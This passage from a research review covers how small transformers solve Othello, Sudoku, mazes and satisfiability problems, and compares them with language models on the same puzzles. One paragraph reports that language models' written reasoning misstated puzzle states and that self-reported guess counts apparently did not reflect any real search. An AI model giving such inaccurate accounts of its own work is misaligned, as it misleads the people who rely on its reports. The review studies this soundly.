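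The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but the map still had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone can't explain the first map's flaws.

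This control doesn't rule out the explanation that Beckmann and colleagues later found, in which the model has a good internal map but represents its position on that map incorrectly. These errors are also systematic, and a map reconstructed from the outputs would misplace every turn after such an error. The reconstruction is good evidence that the system as a whole is incoherent, but it doesn't show which part is at fault.

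A compression test would also suit the Sudoku model. Shuffling the clues, or reaching the same board through a different sequence of placements, shouldn't change which moves are correct. If the model's probabilities changed substantially, they would depend on more than the presence facts.

### One Othello board, or many local rules?

Two Othello models that had looked similar on legal moves and board probes got different results on the same tests. The model trained on random games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed both and broke down immediately after detours. Testing longer predictions can also reveal problems. Yuan and Søgaard's models, trained on the full set of random games, chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but their error rate over two moves was between 2.8% and 6.2%, far higher than it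 would be if mistakes on each move were independent.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model generalises from a few new examples. The researchers label each state 0 or 1 at random, train the model on a small sample and see how it labels other sequences. A model that organises games by their boards should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board. The Othello models instead tended to group sequences by their legal next moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a model can contain a readable board and still generalise from coarser information. The test shows which information new training uses most easily, but the original model may still use the full board.

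How the model computes its board is a separate question. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that it combines many rules about small parts of the board and has no single procedure for updating it. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the other player, and later layers correct it.

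In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of enemy discs, and 1,036 arrangements of squares can make some move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect 75.2% of these arrangements with an F1 score above 0.99. Removing such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which means many neurons must contribute to the prediction. The study's conclusion is a best guess, and its results don't rule out that the model also has a more compact algorithm.

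Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the idea more systematically by training a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees kept the model's accuracy on legal moves high, while fixing those neurons at their average activations sharply reduced it.

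For each square, the researchers also removed the neurons that detect one arrangement that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions where that arrangement made the move legal (the target cases) with positions where only a different arrangement did (the controls). The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points in the target cases and 3.1 in the controls. Outside the central 16 squares, it fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target cases and 0.76% of the controls. This tenfold difference shows that the neurons are specific to their arrangement, but the low rate even in the target cases shows that the model has other ways to find the move.

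Some readers of the original post replied that local rules can implement an algorithm. A program that checks every square for legal moves performs a long series of local checks. If a network performs them all at once, it has no loop, and the checks look like a collection of unrelated rules. On this view, the question is whether a short description could generate the whole collection.

Another reply is based on the architecture. To work out which discs a move flips, the model needs to know who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. If the model completes the board for an earlier move at some layer, it can use that board for the current move only in later layers, so it can't complete the current board by the same layer. The model therefore has to work with partly finished boards, and rules that are usually right may be close to the best it can do.

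Both replies seem right about what an eight-layer network can look like, but neither shows that the Othello model's rules cover every case. Singh and colleagues also note that separate work found circuits carrying disc ownership from move to move, which their trees don't capture. As evidence for a board, Yuan and Søgaard found that a linear map could align the internal vectors of different models, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy and without matched examples. This suggests that the models learn a similar layout, but models that compute the layout in different ways could align just as well.

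### The evidence each study offers

A dash in the table below means that a study's main results include no evidence of that kind. The last column names the controls because several are narrower than a random direction or an untrained network.

| Study and task | Readout | Causal intervention | Replacement by a written program | Random or other control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, mazes | Wall probes | No successful edits | — | — |
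| Spies and colleagues, mazes | Autoencoder features | Adding and removing connections | — | — |
| Brinkmann and colleagues, trees | Probes for edges and partial paths | Swaps between trees | Swaps test a hypothesis, but no program runs in the network | — |
| Saparov and colleagues, graphs | Attention patterns | Changes to attention weights | — | Untrained network |
| Shah and colleagues, Sudoku | Digit rankings in the output | — | — | — |
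| Kniazev and Fijalkow, Sudoku | Probes and neuron activations | Edits to presence facts, removal of heads and neurons | — | Unrelated regions and cells |
| Palumbo and colleagues, 2-SAT | Clause vectors and neuron activations | Replacement of internal states | Yes, stage by stage | — |
| Pan and colleagues, 3-SAT | — | — | Program built into a separate transformer | — |
| Vompa and Tammet, rules | Probe based on output vectors | — | — | — |
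| Selsam and colleagues, satisfiability | Solutions decoded from clusters | — | — | — |
| Rodrigues and Kang, HRM | Probes and autoencoder features | Removal of directions and features, swaps of states | — | Random directions and features |
| Vafa and colleagues, Manhattan | Probes for position | — | — | Untrained network |
| Beckmann and colleagues, Manhattan | Probes and average vectors | Edits to position | — | Random intersections |
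| Li and colleagues, Othello | Board probes | Edits to single discs | — | Untrained network |
| Singh and colleagues, Othello | Decision trees for neurons | Removal of neurons | Trees replace some neurons | Matched board patterns |

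## How far do the findings carry over to other puzzles and to large language models?

Most studies so far have examined one or two small models trained on a single puzzle. Their findings can carry over in three ways: the same model may work the same way on larger puzzles, other models may develop the same mechanism, and the research methods may work on language models even where the mechanisms differ.

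### Larger versions of the same puzzle

Puzzle models usually get worse when inputs are larger than those in their training data. Stan failed on longer lists of connections, for example, and the satisfiability models failed on formulas with more variables. Larger graphs also made path-finding harder to learn.

The decline can be gradual. Davis and colleagues trained LDT, their looped solver that deletes candidates and searches, on Sudokus built from four to six hexagons, with at most 36 cells. They then tested it on larger ones, alongside a version of the network trained to fill the whole grid in one pass:

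| Hexagons | LDT, solved | LDT, wrong answer | One-pass version, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 81.3% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 51.8% |
| 9 | 78.4% | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 3.3% |

Whether a mechanism can extend to a larger puzzle depends on what its parts refer to. The neurons that Kniazev and Fijalkow found for naked singles each belong to one cell of a 9×9 grid, so a tenth row would have no such neurons. The 2-SAT model's neurons respond to assignments of five variables, and a sixth variable would double the number of assignments. On the hexagonal puzzles, LDT's input specifies which groups each cell belongs to, and Davis and colleagues renumber the groups at random for every example. The network can't learn anything about a particular group number, so it has to learn what holds for any cells that share a group. This probably helps it handle layouts it has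 never seen.

### The same mechanism in other models

Few of the mechanisms have been found in more than a handful of models:

| Mechanism | Models examined | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Connection features in mazes | Two, with different position codes | Whether repeated training of one design gives the same code |
| Backward chaining in trees | One | Graphs in which a node has several parents |
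| Path merging in graphs | Three, trained on different sets of graphs | Mazes |
| Row, column and box facts in Sudoku | One, trained on traces with guesses | Traces without guesses, and other training runs |
| Testing every assignment in 2-SAT | One, with five variables | More variables |
| A readable board in Othello | At least eight | Whether they compute the board in the same way |

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models use the same mechanism. Stan and Terry solved mazes about equally well, but Stan used two features to represent a connection and Terry used one.

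A single training run can also be unrepresentative. Davis and colleagues trained each of several versions of LDT three times. The standard version solved 98.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. A version that also passed its hidden activations from one solving step to the next averaged 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so anyone who analyzed only one of its runs could easily have picked an unusual one.

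The same architecture can also behave differently on another puzzle. On Sudoku, HRM's high-level state settles when the model succeeds and wanders when it fails. Rodrigues and Kang tracked this state on 300 mazes and found that it moved mostly along a line, with one direction accounting for 70.6% of the variation and a second for 17.7%.

A puzzle's rules suggest which mechanism would be useful. Sudoku's rules concern fixed groups of cells, so simple facts about each group are enough to determine the candidates. In nurikabe, another pencil puzzle, all the shaded cells must form one connected region. Counting cells in a fixed group can't check this, because two shaded cells may be connected only through a long chain of others. A transformer that solved nurikabe in one pass would need something closer to path merging. Dissecting a trained nurikabe solver would test this prediction.

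### What language models can solve by reasoning alone

Results for language models go out of date quickly. When Giannoulis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025, it solved none of 1,000 Sudokus and got 27.54% of the cells right. Their prompt asked for the final grid without explanation, and the model took six seconds per puzzle, so it had little chance to write out deductions. In May 2025, *Sudoku-Bench* reported that the best model, working without tools, solved under 15% of 100 Sudoku variants, and most of those it solved were 4×4 grids.

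In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and 200 mazes from Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes that ask for the shortest path. None of the models solved any. The researchers repeated the test in October with newer models, using 50 puzzles of each kind:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Hexagonal Sudoku | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
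| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

With only 50 puzzles, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the order of the top two models on Sudoku is uncertain. The October models could write up to 100,000 tokens per puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 reached that limit on 14 Sudokus, and calls to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol ended in technical errors on 6 and 11 Sudokus, respectively. All of these count as failures, so the scores may understate what the models could do with more time.

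Many of the maze failures were formatting errors. Each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. The most common error was a valid path that wasn't the shortest. The same mistake accounts for 31 of LDT's 33 wrong answers on Maze-Hard. Whether a path is the shortest depends on the whole maze, so any solver that mainly checks individual steps could get it wrong, and the shared error doesn't suggest a shared mechanism.

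Performance also varies widely between kinds of puzzle. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. The best model for each kind solved all the norinori puzzles and a third each of the Sudoku and nurikabe puzzles, but only 6.7% of the puzzles in each of three other kinds. Some of these scores come from a second test in which the models made moves one at a time and could ask a program which rules they had broken. In that test, GPT-5.2 solved 56.0% of 84 puzzles, compared with 20.2% when it had to submit a complete solution.

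### Satisfiability: accuracy and hidden structure

For satisfiability, the evidence covers somewhat older models. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 language models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. The models did poorly on formulas with more than about 25 variables, and many called nearly every formula satisfiable. A model that does this can still have high accuracy when most of the test formulas are satisfiable.

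The researchers therefore paired each satisfiable formula with a nearly identical unsatisfiable one, as in NeuroSAT's training data, and counted a pair as correct only when the model classified both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half of the individual formulas right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

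On 2-SAT, GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek-reasoner scored very highly even on pairs with more than 50 variables. The small 2-SAT transformer tests every possible assignment, but these models can't be doing that, because 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ assignments. They may follow chains of implications in their written reasoning, but their scores aren't enough to confirm this.

Parity problems are harder for them. Suppose a formula requires exactly one of x0 and x1 to be true, exactly one of x1 and x2, and exactly one of x0 and x2. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, each pair must add up to 1, so the three pairs together must add up to 3. But each variable occurs in two pairs, so the total must be even. The three requirements therefore can't all be met, although any two of them can.

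*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses large formulas of this type, called Tseitin formulas, to test models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It identifies them as a core weakness, because the clauses encode sums only implicitly and the model has to infer this itself. Limited depth is a less likely cause, since a model that writes out its steps can keep track of whether a sum is odd or even. The harder part is probably inferring that it needs to do so.

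### Where a language model keeps the puzzle

Small maze models output only the finished route, so they have to hold their map in internal vectors, whereas a language model that reasons in text can write the map down.

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and varied how much they could reason before answering. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 mazes with no reasoning, 92 at the low reasoning setting and 96 at the medium setting. Without reasoning, it solved all eight nearly empty mazes, so it could read the pictures, but it solved only two of 15 mazes in which a quarter of the cells were walls.

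The models typically began their written reasoning by converting the picture into a text grid, then listed possible paths step by step, even when the prompt told them not to. This method takes more tokens as mazes grow, and GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten 20×20 mazes before running into token limits. For the Claude models, reading the picture was a larger obstacle. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied the correct text grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 80% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 31% to 90%.

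If the map is in the text, a search for a complete map in the residual stream may find little, because the model could look up each cell in the grid it has written when it needs it. Researchers could test this by changing one wall in the written grid, leaving the original picture alone, and seeing which version the route follows.

A language model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of the puzzle. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) describes Sudoku solutions in which Claude Sonnet 4 said a cell had only one candidate when several digits were still possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noticed its errors and went back, but in one case it reported that every column was valid when column 6 contained two 2s. Zhang and colleagues also asked models how many guesses they had made on each 3-SAT formula. For a real solver, that number peaks where formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.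 The numbers the models reported generally showed no such peak, so they probably don't reflect an actual search.

### Probing language models on grids

The difference in format also makes language models harder to probe. Kniazev and Fijalkow's model reads a placement such as `R3C5=9` as one token, whereas a language model may receive a row as a string of digits and have to count to find the fifth column. A fact about one cell can be spread over several tokens, and there is no obvious counterpart to the marker at the end of the clues. A language model also may not have a direction reserved for "row 3 contains a 9", because Sudoku is a tiny part of its training. It might instead use general directions for "member of this group" and fill in the details for each puzzle.

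*From Text to Space* (2025) deals with the first problem by averaging a language model's activations over all the input tokens. The study described grids in six formats. For each format and each of the model's 32 layers, it trained a linear regression on 90% of the data to predict the complete grid from the average, then tested it on the other 10%. Control regressions, trained with the grids shuffled among the examples, predicted extremely badly.

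This control shows that the averages contain information about the grid, but a plain average of the input tokens might contain it too, as with the Sudoku clues. An untrained network would be a better baseline. The study also trained regressions on one format and tested them on the others. This is a stricter test of a shared spatial representation, because the tokens differ between formats.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) tests whether a model's mistakes can be detected from its internal state. A diffusion language model fills in masked positions over several steps and can mask a position again to change it. The study trained a detector to distinguish right from wrong cells in 4×4 Sudokus and tested it on puzzles outside its training data. Among 73 final grids that contained both kinds of cell, the detector ranked a wrong cell as more likely to be wrong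 than a correct one from the same puzzle 81.7% of the time on average. Ranking cells by the model's own confidence succeeded 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

Comparing cells within one puzzle prevents the detector from scoring well just by recognising hard puzzles. It also avoids the problem with HRM's correctness probe, which did about as well as calling every cell correct. The gap between the detector and the model's confidence suggests that the model contains information about its errors that its confidence doesn't reflect. But researchers would have to change that information inside the model to show that it affects the answers.

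These results are early. In mid-2025, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* noted that researchers had growing evidence of structured representations of space in language models but had not yet explicitly uncovered full spatial world models.

### How far ahead do language models plan?

A maze solver must choose the right branch before writing its first step. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a transformer's processing of a prompt already reveals about later tokens. They trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture from scratch on two tasks: continuing sentences from an artificial grammar and finding paths through graphs.

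Their method compresses a large set of internal vectors into a single code, using an autoencoder that chooses from a fixed list of codes. It then measures the mutual information between the code A for the prompt and the code B for the state that determines a later token:

I(A; B) = Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The mutual information between A and B is zero if they are independent, and one bit if each has two equally likely values and they always match. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns without labels, so it can't learn to compute a fact the analyst chose. But the compression discards information, so the numbers are useful only for comparisons within an experiment.

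On the grammar, the information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token, but in path-finding it remained high. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than about the first, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to working backwards from the goal.

They also tested whether the models keep alternatives. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. In one example, both 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 lead from node 1 to node 2. When the model wrote one correct path, the researchers divided its information about the other correct path by its information about the decoy:

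| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models kept more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. They may not have compared the two routes, though, because a model that merges sets of reachable nodes would store both correct paths anyway. The study didn't edit the models, so it can't show that the stored alternative affects the output. Although these models are built as language models, the path-finding ones learned only path-finding.

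Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025 provides causal evidence from a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", became active at the end of the first line, before it wrote the second. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the second line with a different word. Inserting a feature for "green" made it write a line that led to "green".

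In this experiment, as in the one that added a connection to a maze model's map, the researchers changed a specific feature, and the output changed as the feature's meaning predicts. This shows that a language model can represent several possible endings and write towards one of them. Finding a route through a maze also requires each step to be legal, and a rhyme imposes no comparable chain of constraints on the words before it.

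### Do small models guide work on large ones?

One argument for studying small models is that their failures can help researchers predict where larger ones will fail. Shah and colleagues' small transformer failed on most Sudokus when it had to fill the cells from top left to bottom right, and a larger language model forced to answer in that order should have the same trouble.

Davis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as LDT, to output the 81 digits of a solution in order with no reasoning. They trained separate models on 1,000 puzzles of each type. Answers were right 98.6% of the time with one randomly placed blank, 55.9% with 16 blanks and 8.7% with 32. On 256 ordinary Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, the final model produced no correct answer in 32 attempts at each. LDT solved 96.54% after training on 1,000 puzzles without any relabelled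 or rotated copies.

The result fits the prediction but doesn't show that the order of the digits caused it. Other possible causes are that LDT loops over its layers and uses search, and that 1,000 examples are few for a language model. A version of Qwen trained to fill the same puzzles in a solver's order would be a better comparison.

Small models also help researchers test their tools. Work on the Manhattan taxi model showed that a direction can be good for reading a fact but poor for changing it, and work on the Othello model showed that a probe can fail because the analyst chose the wrong labels. Neither problem depends on the model being small. The maze studies have also influenced which questions researchers ask. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites their findings as background for its tests of language models on mazes.

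The main reasons to doubt that the findings carry over concern the mechanisms. A small model trained only on Sudoku can dedicate a neuron to each cell, but a language model needs its capacity for many other tasks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the same architecture had a long lookahead on one task and a short one on another, so even planning depends on the training data. Also, a language model that writes out a grid may not need an internal map of it.

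On this evidence, the methods and warnings from small models seem much more likely to transfer than the circuits. The Sudoku findings would be a good place to check. Researchers could give an open language model a partly filled grid, train probes for the digits present in each row, column and box, and compare them with probes for random groups of nine cells. They could then edit the model's activations to mark a digit as used, and separately add that digit to the written grid. If only the written change affected the next placement, the model would be reading the state from its text rather than relying on presence facts as the small model does.
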